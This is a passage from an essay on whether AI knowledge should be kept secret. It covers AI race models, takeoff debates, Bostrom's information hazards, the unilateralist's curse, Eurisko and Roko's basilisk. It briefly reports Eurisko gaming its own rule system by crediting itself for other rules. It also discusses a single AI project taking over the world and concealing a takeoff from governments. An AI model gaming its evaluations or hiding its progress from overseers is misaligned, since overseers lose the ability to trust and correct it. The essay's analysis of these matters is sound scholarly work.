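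If the threshold was high, officials needed to worry only about other large projects, not amateurs. Sandberg compared this with the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a policy group that expected nanotechnology to be expensive to start and easy to extend afterwards. It wanted a single international project to develop the technology first and run it as a benign monopoly, giving restricted fabricators to nearly everyone so that nobody needed to build a rival. Sandberg disagreed with much of this, but he supposed that people who believed in case 8 would reason the same way about AI. He also warned that a government with a "Technology Authority" for one invention would probably extend it to the next.

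He thought believers in a high threshold should go public if they expected to join the central project and approved of it, or if their own large project had a reasonable chance in a race. If they distrusted the central project, they should keep quiet, because publicity would help to create it. Releasing code would make little difference, since most readers could not afford to use it, but the few who understood it might offer useful criticism. In case 7, where hardly anyone takes AI seriously, believers who want a central project have to persuade officials to fund it, while the officials' indifference helps those who fear one.

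The advice also depends on whether a person thinks AI would be safe by default and whether they trust whoever would run a central project. The table includes neither belief, so two people who agree on all three of Sandberg's questions can still reach opposite conclusions about publishing.

Sandberg concluded that people who believed in seed AI would mostly keep quiet about it, and that others had probably reached the same conclusion and were "hacking away in cellars". This is hard to test, because outsiders cannot distinguish secret projects from an absence of projects. The believers he knew of spoke publicly. In November 2000 Brian Atkins (2000), in *Humor*, had told the Extropians that the Singularity Institute knew of a competing project, due by about 2003, with a "greater than zero" chance of "waking up". He did not name the project, but he publicized the idea that a seed AI might be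 near and within the reach of a small group.

Their need for money and recruits probably explains this. Sandberg assumed that a believer could choose to work in a cellar, but the institute depended on donations and had to tell donors why its work mattered. Yudkowsky also opposed coercion and could not accept the raids that Sandberg thought publicity would bring, so he could speak freely only as long as officials did not believe him.

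A high threshold might not shut out amateurs either, if enough of them joined forces. In August 1999 Bradbury (1999), in *IA vs. AI (vs. humanity)*, imagined an open-source "AI@home" that would run on millions of private computers, as SETI@home did to search for signals from other civilisations. He doubted that any government could build a bigger machine, but added that a single participant could remove the safety interlocks. His project would therefore have combined the resources of case 8 with the lack of control of case 6.

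### Whether one team could pull far ahead

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) is MIRI's collection of blog posts from November and December 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over Sandberg's first two questions. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff by a single AI, which he called a "foom". He thought it would take weeks or hours, according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, but he said in 2008 that even two years would be fast enough for his argument.

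Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that would develop a set of tools that improved one another, keep the main improvements to itself, and stay closed until it could suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to improve the tools of the people who built computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never came close to taking over anything, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

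Hanson thought that Engelbart had not missed any great insight, but that useful tools also need thousands of small improvements. These usually come from a large community of builders and users, while a closed team has to find them all itself. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did very little to improve the minds that designed them, whereas an AI that rewrote itself would become a better designer each time. If he was right, Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about a seed AI, but so is the history of any other earlier invention.

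Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what sharing could achieve. Hanson listed conditions that keep the winner of a technological race from getting too far ahead, such as competitors learning from leaks, using common standards or owning shares in one another. He attributed the fairly even spread of farming and industry mainly to how easily information leaked. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added that projects with similar values are more likely to share.

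In a comment on 29 November, Yudkowsky described three possible landscapes. In the first, progress is smooth enough that nobody takes everything even if nobody shares. In the second, a secretive leader's advantages would compound until it pulled away from the others, but sharing would prevent this. In the third, progress contains cliffs, so one more discovery could let a single project take over the world even if everyone had shared everything until then. A project could also leave a sharing agreement and build up private advantages while watching what the others published. A decision to share determines who wins only in the second landscape. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably belonged to the second and AI to the third.

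He gave a technical reason for expecting AI projects to share little. If two differently built programs each form a concept of an apple, their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language", and neither can simply copy what the other has learned. Hanson answered that the projects of the day were incompatible because researchers wanted to publish papers, and that commercial developers would settle on standards. He thought a loner starting from scratch would rarely beat a group whose members could build on one another's improvements.

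Hanson also worried that any group could treat a new technology as a war that only one side would survive, and that if enough people believed this it would become true, because nobody would dare to cooperate. He therefore wanted people to avoid "sloppy discussion" of total war. When Yudkowsky asked whether some statements were "true but forbidden to speak", Hanson said he did not want to forbid anything. Like Sandberg, Hanson thought talk about powerful AI could change what governments and rivals did, but he recommended careful talk over silence. Carl Shulman, a guest in the debate, had already written that any US or Chinese president who understood the issues would nationalise a company on the verge of running human minds on computers.

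The debate also showed how the need to hide a takeoff depends on its speed. Hanson pointed out that if a two-year takeoff became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping such a project secure for two years would be difficult "but is hardly unheard-of". A team barely needs to conceal a week-long takeoff, because nobody could react in time. In a slower takeoff, a team that wants to take over has much more to hide, and everyone else has more reason to insist on seeing its progress.

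### A model of the race

Shulman returned to the subject with two colleagues from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). They built a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first AI, and asked whether the teams were safer when they knew how good their rivals were.

In the model, each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

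Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, *e*. If enmity is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if enmity is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in ability matter more than anything a team can gain by cutting corners. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

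Armstrong and his colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge. If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety of µ/(*en*). If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). If every team knows every team's capability, the leader chooses a safety equal to its lead over the second team, divided by *e*. Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

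The last formula follows from what the second team could do. Suppose Team A has a capability of 1.2 and Team B has 1.0, with enmity at 1 and µ at 2. A leads by 0.2, so B can draw level by setting its safety 0.2 below A's. If A's safety is above 0.2, B can draw level and still have some chance of success, which it prefers to letting A win. A therefore cuts its safety to 0.2, where B would have to abandon all precautions to keep up, and A wins with an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

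If A and B each knew only their own capability, A would choose a safety level of 0.6 and B 0.5. A would still win, and the risk would be 40 per cent, half the risk when they know they are close. If they knew neither capability, both would choose complete safety.

Knowing a rival's capability can also remove the danger. If A has a capability of 1.8 and B only 0.4, A can see that B cannot catch up and takes every precaution. Without that knowledge, A would choose a safety level of 0.9 and run a 10 per cent risk. For two teams, the paper's formulas average over every possible pair of capabilities and give the following chances of disaster.

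| What the teams know | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when enmity is high, but it is safer in the second column. There, even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety of only two-thirds when it doesn't know its rival's capability. If it knows that it leads by 0.5 or more, it can choose complete safety. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private or public knowledge, but whether teams should reveal their capabilities to one another depends on enmity and on how much ability matters. The paper's abstract is therefore too general when it states that danger increases the more the teams know.

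Complete ignorance, the safest state, is also hard to preserve. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to this state, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. Teams learn more about their own chances with each success, so their ignorance tends to disappear as the race goes on.

The information in this model is about capability, which a team could reveal without revealing its code. Publishing the code would change capabilities by helping trailing teams catch up. When capabilities are public, a smaller lead makes the leader less careful. But Armstrong and his colleagues also listed shared technology and joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity, which makes the leader more careful. Since the leader's safety is its lead divided by its enmity, sharing code makes a race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than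 it reduces the lead. Sharing code between friendly teams might do that, but publishing it to everyone would narrow the lead without necessarily reducing enmity.

### When it helps to know

In Armstrong's model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Its "decisiveness" parameter, *m*, sets how reliably a better score leads to victory. When *m* is 0, the winner is random, and as *m* approaches infinity, the results approach those of Armstrong's model.

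For one set of values, with enmity at 0.9, they found that public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* was above about 6, and safer below that. When *m* is about 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 65 per cent of the time, whereas in Armstrong's model it would always win. When luck matters this much, a state gains little by cutting corners, even if it knows the race is close. A state that cannot see its rival may still fear that it is behind and take risks to catch up.

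Someone who expects a hard takeoff thinks that a tiny lead will settle everything. In the models, this means very high decisiveness (*m*), which is a reason to keep capabilities private. Someone who expects gradual progress, as Hibbard did, should expect a lower *m* and favour disclosure. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought that decisiveness would usually rise as a technology matured, so a policy of disclosure that was right in the early years could become dangerous near the end.

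They illustrated the model with the Cold War missile race. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would stop competing. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the Americans built missiles as fast as they could. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to their 40. Emery-Xu and his colleagues suggested that credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But Khrushchev was bluffing because he had so few missiles, and a state in that position has the strongest reason to refuse inspection.

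The launch of the satellite Sputnik that October taught the Americans the opposite lesson, that they were in a close race, and they sped up. These examples were chosen to explain a theory and do not test it. Historians could give other reasons for both decisions.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) casts some doubt on the hope that a competitor that can see it is losing will slow down. Pairs of human participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices had higher payoffs and moved a player ahead faster, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. Players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. However, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the mathematical models hurts everyone.

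The teams and states in these models each make one choice and cannot respond to what the others do. In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh removed that restriction by studying two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and prefer to stop too. If each learns this only after a delay, each may be afraid to stop first, and they can race until disaster.

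Even here, more transparency did not always help. When the firms trusted each other only moderately, faster detection could tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. With still faster detection, stopping became safe again. In September, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) modeled firms that could slow down and speed up as they liked while safety research advanced at a steady rate. Two firms could hold each other to a safe pace if the danger was high enough. But if a firm could hide its best system for a time, it could build a larger lead before its rival reacted, which made restraint harder to maintain.

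A team that knows about its rival can thus work out how many corners it must cut to win, which is the effect that worried Armstrong, but it can also hold back on condition that the rival does the same. Real developers make many decisions over several years and watch one another closely, so the later models describe them better, provided that developers can detect a rival's change of pace before it produces a decisive lead.

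### The takeoff assumptions in 2026

Developers now use AI in the research that produces the next AI, so the answer to Sandberg's first question is a partial yes. Progress has also become faster. *Two kinds of test-time scaling* (Tillman, 2026) attributes a recent speed-up largely to models that compute more while working out an answer. But the gains have come over months and years, and several companies have made them at about the same time. This is much faster than Hibbard's decades of gradual learning but much slower than a foom of weeks or hours. A faster takeoff is still possible, since AI's contribution to the research is still growing.

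Building frontier AI has turned out to take enormous amounts of money and computing power. In March 2025 OpenAI announced that it was raising $40 billion, and the largest data centres are easy to see in satellite pictures. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* quotes Yudkowsky's 2011 remark that when a government tries to develop AI, what happens "is nothing". He allowed that this might change as technology advanced, and it did. No programmer working alone is known to have started a takeoff.

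Sandberg treated the threshold as fixed, but it moves. Within a year or two, small groups can run or imitate systems that only the richest companies could build at first. Keeping a leading system's code secret may therefore delay the system's spread without preventing it. Published code that comes with a trained model also helps amateurs more than Sandberg expected, because they can skip training, the most expensive part of the work.

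Hanson's view of sharing has held up in some respects. Most leading models use similar architectures and learn from much of the same human writing, and a developer can train one model on the answers of another. Projects can therefore learn from one another without merging their programs' internal concepts. But Hanson had also written that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture would never produce human-level intelligence. The success of general systems trained on enormous amounts of text makes that look wrong, and fits better with Yudkowsky's view that one system would learn many jobs.

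People now expect the effect to be large, which puts the world closest to Sandberg's case 8. The marines in his forecast have not come for hobbyists, but the forecast applied to officials who thought hobbyists could build the dangerous system, so it remains largely untested. The large developers have behaved more like the people he advised who had a chance in a race, and they speak openly about the power of what they are building. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. In September Amodei publicly called for developers to pace their work, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. By November, *Prizes,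 Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) had applied a race model to a White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Publicity about the stakes has not brought equal openness about progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy and make public debate about the risks harder. From above, a data centre looks much the same whether it is serving customers or training an unannounced system. Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden capabilities centres on this gap between what companies release and what they have internally. A company with a strong unreleased system can learn from everything its rivals publish while they learn little about its progress. Yudkowsky thought this was one way a project could win even after the others had agreed to share.

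## Information hazards: the definition and two disputed cases

Anders Sandberg's 2003 advice was for people who believed in one particular technology. Nick Bostrom, later his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked more generally how true information can do harm. He circulated a draft of *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2009) before a philosophy journal published the finished paper (Bostrom, 2011).

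Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He left out false information because many of the ways it causes harm are obvious. He also did not try to work out how common or serious these hazards are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

The definition is very broad. Bostrom's examples range from the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon to his grandfather giving away the result of a football match. Even medical advances that save infants count, because they might lead to overpopulation. Calling a discovery an information hazard therefore means only that it could do harm, and anyone who wants to keep it secret still has to show that secrecy would be better. The term became popular among people who worry about human extinction, and Convergence Analysis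 later tried to clear up misconceptions about it in *What are information hazards?*

### How true information does harm

Bostrom classified information hazards partly by what one person passes to another. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. The source code of a working seed AI would be a data hazard. So would the file of numbers that makes up a trained model capable of breaking into other people's computers, since anyone with the file could run the model without understanding how it works.

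An idea hazard can do harm without such details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, from which a suitably prepared developer can work out the rest. Sometimes a developer only needs to learn that something can be done. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept most of the method secret. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model of roughly similar ability. DeepSeek may already have been pursuing the same approach, but after o1's release it knew the approach could work.

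Information can also be dangerous when it is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and Bostrom argued that drawing attention to the most potent ones shortens the search, which he called an attention hazard. For example, if a safety group tests fifty published ways of removing a model's safeguards and announces which takes the least effort, it reveals no new method, but it saves abusers from having to test them all. The more thorough the group's testing, the more useful its report is to them.

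Template hazards come from examples that people copy, sometimes without noticing. A company that skips its safety tests and beats its competitors to market gives them an example to follow, even if it never shares any technical information.

A signalling hazard comes from what a statement reveals about the speaker. Bostrom observed that some subjects attract cranks, so able researchers avoid them to protect their reputations, or study them with needless formalism that cranks would struggle to mimic. In the 2000s, an academic who wrote about machines taking over the world risked being taken for a crank. Secrecy would make this problem worse, because a subject becomes respectable only when well-regarded people discuss it openly.

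Bostrom also classified hazards by their effects. A development hazard arises when progress in some field gives people new capabilities that can cause harm, whether or not they have any particular enemy. He pointed out that AI researchers may benefit from advances in neuroscience, probability theory and semiconductor physics. An engineer who makes chips twice as fast may therefore bring a dangerous AI closer without thinking about AI. Withholding a paper is unlikely to prevent this, since no single paper adds much to the danger.

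A team's own discoveries can also endanger it if its enemies obtain them. Bostrom considered a country with a large military lead that cannot keep its weapons secret for more than about one generation. If it invents new weapons faster, its enemies also copy them faster, so both sides end up with more destructive weapons and the lead stays the same. Such a country might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. The same reasoning counts against Yudkowsky's plan for a closed team that would finish first, unless the takeoff is so fast that the race ends before anything leaks.

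### What restricting knowledge costs

Bostrom thought that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing. The benefits of knowledge may be so large that people invest too little in it even after they count the harm, and ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. Where a response is needed, there are alternatives to censorship. People can put less effort into discovering certain things, and when the danger comes from knowing only part of the truth, they can publish the rest.

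Clumsily suppressing an idea may also backfire, because an adversary who notices may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example was *Spycatcher*, the "rather dull" memoir of a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Bostrom warned that secrecy policies have often served special interests. He quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, so they unsurprisingly regard publication as a threat to national security. Kantrowitz believed that openness in peacetime would make a country militarily stronger, even if its rivals were not open. Bostrom added that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on protecting their dealings from scrutiny.

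But openness has drawbacks too. Bostrom cited a study of the committee that sets American interest rates, which found that members voiced less dissent once they knew detailed transcripts of their meetings would be published. If an AI company had to publish every internal discussion of safety, its staff might stop raising doubts.

Bostrom ended with two possible policies and did not choose between them. Society could decide which fields to promote and which to impede, with help from outsiders, because scholars tend to favour their own subjects. Or it could defend free inquiry without exception and accept the harm that some discoveries do. He thought perhaps the best argument for the second policy was itself about an information hazard. Norms of truth-seeking are fragile, and people may weaken them each time they make a convenient exception.

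### When any one person can publish

Suppose five laboratories discover the same method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. All five want what is best for everyone, but each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging the method and publishing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five keep quiet is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore 41 per cent. With ten laboratories it would be 65 per cent.

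*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) named this problem and showed that it arises even when everyone involved is altruistic. The most optimistic member of the group decides for all of them, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that member is likely to be. LessWrong members had the same worry about a nearly finished AI whose source code was public. The numbers depend on the laboratories making mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same consultant, they would tend to be wrong together, and the risk would stay closer to 10 per cent.

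As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. Members of a group could follow it by discussing the evidence and deciding together, by deferring to the group's view even when they disagreed, or by each working out privately what it would mean to be the only one in favour.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compared the problem to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. A bidder who understands this bids lower. A laboratory can reason similarly, since its decision to publish changes the outcome only if the other four have kept quiet.

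Suppose publication was equally likely to be good or bad before anyone studied the method, and each laboratory judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. A laboratory that favours publishing has odds of 9 to 1 that it is right. Each laboratory that independently reached the opposite conclusion divides those odds by nine. If all four others did so, the odds fall to 1 to 729, and the laboratory should not publish. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects every kind of agent. But in practice, a laboratory that has heard nothing from the others may not know whether they rejected publication or never discovered the method.

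A vote avoids some of this guesswork. If each laboratory also has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a method that would do good, the decision rule has the following effects.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful method gets out | Chance that a beneficial method stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

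A rule that lets any laboratory block publication reverses the problem, since the most pessimistic laboratory then decides for everyone. Majority voting is best if wrongly publishing and wrongly withholding are equally bad. If publishing could kill everyone and secrecy would only delay a useful tool, it may be worth requiring unanimous agreement to publish.

Critics objected that a habit of conforming would entrench mistakes. Bostrom had described in *Information Hazards* how this can happen. In his example, hundreds of music fans are driving to a festival and reach a junction with vandalized signs. Each driver has a two-thirds chance of remembering the way. The first two turn right. The third remembers that the road goes left, but thinks it more likely that his own memory is wrong than that both earlier drivers are, so he follows them. Everyone behind does the same. There is a one-in-nine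 chance that the first two were wrong, in which case all the fans get lost and the festival is cancelled. If thick fog had kept the drivers from seeing the cars ahead, about two-thirds of the fans would have arrived. If laboratories copy one another's silence in this way, five votes for silence may contain little more information than one or two.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has usually helped society, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues admitted history does not clearly support their principle. Galileo's contemporaries would have been poor judges of whether he should publish. But history is a biased guide to the worst cases, because nobody would be left to record a release that killed everyone. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already conform too much when they decide things by themselves, and that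 this instinct might happen to be about right when any of them could act for the whole group. If so, deliberately trying to conform would make them too cautious.

The principle is also difficult to apply in practice, because a laboratory that has discovered something alone cannot ask four others what they think of it without revealing it. Asking would create the group of five that the principle was meant to protect against.

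### Eurisko

Yudkowsky had applied the idea of dangerous knowledge to a real program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, in 2009. Eurisko was a system of rules that altered other rules. It became famous for winning a 1981 national tournament of the space-battle game *Traveller*, in which contestants designed fleets on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits. Eurisko fought simulated battles overnight, and each morning Lenat removed bad rules and added others. Most entrants brought about twenty large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and it won easily, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*. It won again the next year under changed rules. Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit.

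Eurisko also developed ways to cheat. According to a LessWrong wiki entry by Alex_Altair, Dixon-Luinenburg and cubefox, one rule inserted its own name as the creator of other useful rules, which made Eurisko use that rule more often.

At first Yudkowsky wanted Eurisko's code, which Lenat never released. In December 1999, in *EURISKO article obtained* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he told the Extropians that he had been looking for one of Lenat's articles since he was about fourteen, and asked whether anyone had an electronic copy of the source code. He called Eurisko the "current record holder in seed AI". The next day he added that he had emailed Lenat and received no reply. Other subscribers offered to help, and in *Resend* (Yudkowsky, 1999) he wrote that he expected to get at least a paper copy. In these messages, nobody mentioned any danger in sharing the code.

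Ten years later, in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a programmer in Russia complained on LessWrong that nobody had ever reproduced Lenat's results and proposed that the site's members write an open-source version of the program. Yudkowsky replied that this approach led to general AI but not to Friendly AI. He doubted that Lenat had withheld the code for that reason, but he was "glad the source code isn't published" and thought that rebuilding the program would not help humanity.

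Yudkowsky explained that a Friendly AI would have to change itself precisely, which required a precise theory of how its intelligence worked. Eurisko kept whatever seemed to work. He said this approach would lead to "shattered planets" if followed far enough, though he did not claim that Eurisko had gone that far. When someone asked whether he really thought AI was so easy, he answered that anything even slightly more impressive than earlier self-modifying programs had a noticeable chance of ending in disaster, because he did not know how many steps remained.

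Some members thought this absurd given the state of AI. One cited a 2005 paper by leading researchers whose program had learned to control a simulated monkey in a five-by-five-square playroom. Another replied that human and great ape brains are very similar yet differ enormously in what they can achieve, so slow progress did not rule out a sudden jump.

Others attacked secrecy itself. One member compared Yudkowsky's position to "security by obscurity", the practice of protecting a computer system by hiding how it works. The member argued that well-meaning researchers should know as much as malicious ones so that they could build a defensive AI. This would help only if the defensive AI was safe, and Yudkowsky argued that nobody could build a safe one by Eurisko's method, whatever their intentions.

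A member called rwallace thought the warning was more dangerous than the program. He argued that humanity would not survive indefinitely on one planet with dwindling resources, and that it needed much better software to develop the technology to leave. He thought fear of AI might drive away the people who could write that software. He imagined a young researcher who would have made a crucial discovery by rebuilding Eurisko but quietly took a job at the games company Electronic Arts instead.

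Another member split this argument into six claims and guessed the probability of each. The two lowest were 1 per cent, for the claim that fear of AI would be what stopped the crucial work, and 5 per cent, for the claim that the opportunity for scientific progress would soon close. The probability of all six together came to about 1 in 50,000. The same method would make Yudkowsky's fear look improbable too, since for Eurisko's code to cause a catastrophe, the program had to work as Lenat described, amateurs had to improve it enormously, and they had to keep going after it began to do alarming things.

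Several members doubted that Eurisko had worked at all. One suspected a "mechanical Turk", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside, and was surprised that Yudkowsky believed in a program whose code only its author had seen. If Lenat had exaggerated, the code was harmless, but members could not judge the danger because he had not shared it.

The warning also failed to keep people away. One member said it had made him want to join in even more. Yudkowsky answered that this was why he avoided discussing dangerous approaches until somebody he could influence proposed one. "Plenty of idiots to take it as an instruction manual," he wrote. Another member had meanwhile put Lenat's detailed papers online, but the programmer who proposed the project read them for half an hour and still could not work out the program's main loop.

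Later in the same thread, someone found a thesis by Ken Haase, a researcher who claimed to have improved on Eurisko, and asked whether posting the link would be irresponsible, although the thesis was "not actually hard to find". Posting the link was a possible attention hazard in Bostrom's terms, because it would reveal nothing new but would direct people already interested in building a self-improving program to the thesis.

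### The code turns up

Lenat died in August 2023. That November, by his own account in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a programmer using the name White_Flame noticed that Lenat's doctoral thesis named the files containing AM, Eurisko's predecessor, and told readers how to "steal" them. He searched for the file names and found both programs in a public archive of Stanford's old AI laboratory. The archive had kept them behind a password, which it removed after Lenat's death.

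Another programmer soon got Eurisko running with almost no changes. The instructions in *EURISKO* (seveno4) take a few minutes to follow, and anyone can download the code. No known disaster has followed. Running the program does not reproduce the tournament victories, but it refutes the suspicion that Lenat had no working program. It also fits his own conclusion that Eurisko eventually ran out of useful new rules. He spent the following decades giving another system, Cyc, the common sense he thought Eurisko lacked.

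The release shows that the original code was not dangerous by itself, even on computers vastly faster than Lenat's. Yudkowsky had been more worried about what enthusiasts might build from it, and the release was a poor test of that. By late 2023, people who wanted to experiment with powerful AI had large language models and little reason to extend a program from the early 1980s. More of them might have tried if the code had come out in 2009, but Lenat's own difficulties suggest that they would have got stuck too. The code's unavailability therefore had a doubtful benefit, and it left researchers unable to check one of the best-known results in their field for four decades.

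### Roko's basilisk

On 14 July 2010, someone cited the Eurisko thread in a LessWrong discussion titled "Some Thoughts Are Too Dangerous For Brains to Think". Nine days later, a member called Roko posted an idea that Yudkowsky considered too dangerous to think.

Roko supposed that people would one day build a benevolent superintelligence, which would wish they had built it sooner, since delay means more deaths. The machine could not go back in time to hurry them. But if people in 2010 could foresee that it would punish anyone who had known how much was at stake and had not given all they could, fear might make them give more. The machine might therefore have a reason to carry out the punishments. It would gain nothing by punishing people who had never thought of this, because they could not have responded to the threat. On this argument, reading the post itself put a person in danger. The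 idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it.

There are good reasons to reject Roko's argument. Once the machine exists, punishing people cannot change whether they donated, so Roko needed an unusual theory of rational choice in which the machine carries out a policy of punishment because people could have predicted it. A person who refuses to give in to threats removes the reason for making them. Also, nobody in 2010 could predict a superintelligence well enough to know whether it would punish people who failed to donate or people who did.

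Yudkowsky responded with an angry comment, partly in capital letters. He called Roko an idiot and wrote that people should not think in detail about whether superintelligences might blackmail them, because only such thoughts could give the machines a motive. He complained that Roko had been clever enough to have "a genuinely dangerous thought" but not to keep quiet about it. He then deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong. The ban lasted about five years.

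Part of this reasoning has a parallel in *Information Hazards*, which does not mention Roko. Bostrom observed that a blackmailer has no power over a target who doesn't know about the threat. His definition covers only true information, but this can include facts about what a mistaken belief implies. In one of his examples, Bob believes everything in a certain scripture and does not know that it tells him to drink sea water. The instruction is bad, but it is true that the scripture contains it, and learning this could kill Bob. Similarly, a reader who already held Roko's assumptions could be harmed by learning where they led.

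The harm people actually reported was distress. Roko mentioned in the post that someone at the Singularity Institute had suffered terrible nightmares about the possibility. He therefore had some evidence before posting that the idea could hurt people, and could have asked a few members privately whether to publish it.

The deletion made readers who had missed the post curious about what could be too dangerous to read on a site devoted to rational discussion, and copies circulated elsewhere. RationalWiki, a website that criticises pseudoscience, published a long account with advice for people the idea had upset. In July 2014 the magazine *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Four years later newspapers reported that a joke about the basilisk had brought Elon Musk and the musician Grimes together. Most strange posts on LessWrong never reached a national magazine,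 but nobody can know how far this idea would have spread if Yudkowsky had left it alone.

The ban also made it hard for LessWrong members to correct what other sites said. Many accounts claimed that Yudkowsky and his followers believed in the basilisk, and the people best able to explain the flaws in the basilisk argument could not do so on their own forum. A list of objections would have helped anyone frightened by a copy of the post.

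Yudkowsky gave his explanation on Reddit in 2014. He said he had never thought Roko was right. He had been shocked that Roko, believing he had discovered an idea that would cause people to be tortured, had immediately posted it online. The post also seemed close to a large class of possible hazards that "presented no potential benefit to anyone", so he saw no reason to run even a small risk. He admitted that shouting at Roko had been foolish and that he should have made clear that his anger did not mean he agreed.

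This explanation is hard to reconcile with his first comment, which called the thought dangerous but did not say that the argument failed. If he was worried about related ideas that might work, he could still have said that this one did not. His rule is reasonable for an idea with no benefits, but the chance to criticise the post was a benefit, and members lost it. He might also have attracted less attention by quietly removing the post as off-topic.

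### Evidence that silence was right

Anyone who defends withholding information has to show that somebody was likely to misuse it, had not obtained it from another source, and would have done more damage with it than everyone else suffered by going without it. Showing that the information could have done harm is not enough.

Historians have some evidence of this kind from the Second World War. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded the physicist Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite absorbed few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that contained impurities and found that it absorbed more. The German project chose heavy water, which was scarce. Fermi's figures might have revealed the error. Historians still disagree about how much the error slowed the Germans, but they have evidence to work with because the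 Allies captured the scientists and their papers.

No such records exist for a secret about AI that nobody has misused. If no disaster follows, the person who kept the secret can say silence prevented it, and a sceptic can say there was never any danger. Outsiders can't know which of them is right without seeing the information. Someone without a real discovery can make the same claim as someone with one, and both may gain status from it, as Kantrowitz warned. The secret-keeper may also be sincerely mistaken, since few people have had a chance to find the flaw.

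Some precautions would make such claims easier to check. A researcher can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a document, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but later proves that they have not changed. This would stop anyone from inventing an impressive secret afterwards. A date for reconsidering publication would also help, as Lenat's password did by accident. Outside experts could read the document in confidence and say whether they agree that it is dangerous, but each of them might leak it. If each of five experts has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is nearly 10 per cent. The Singularity Institute, which later kept some of its research private, would have had to weigh that risk against its need for trust from donors who could not read the work they were funding.

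## Secret research and outside judgement at the Singularity Institute and MIRI

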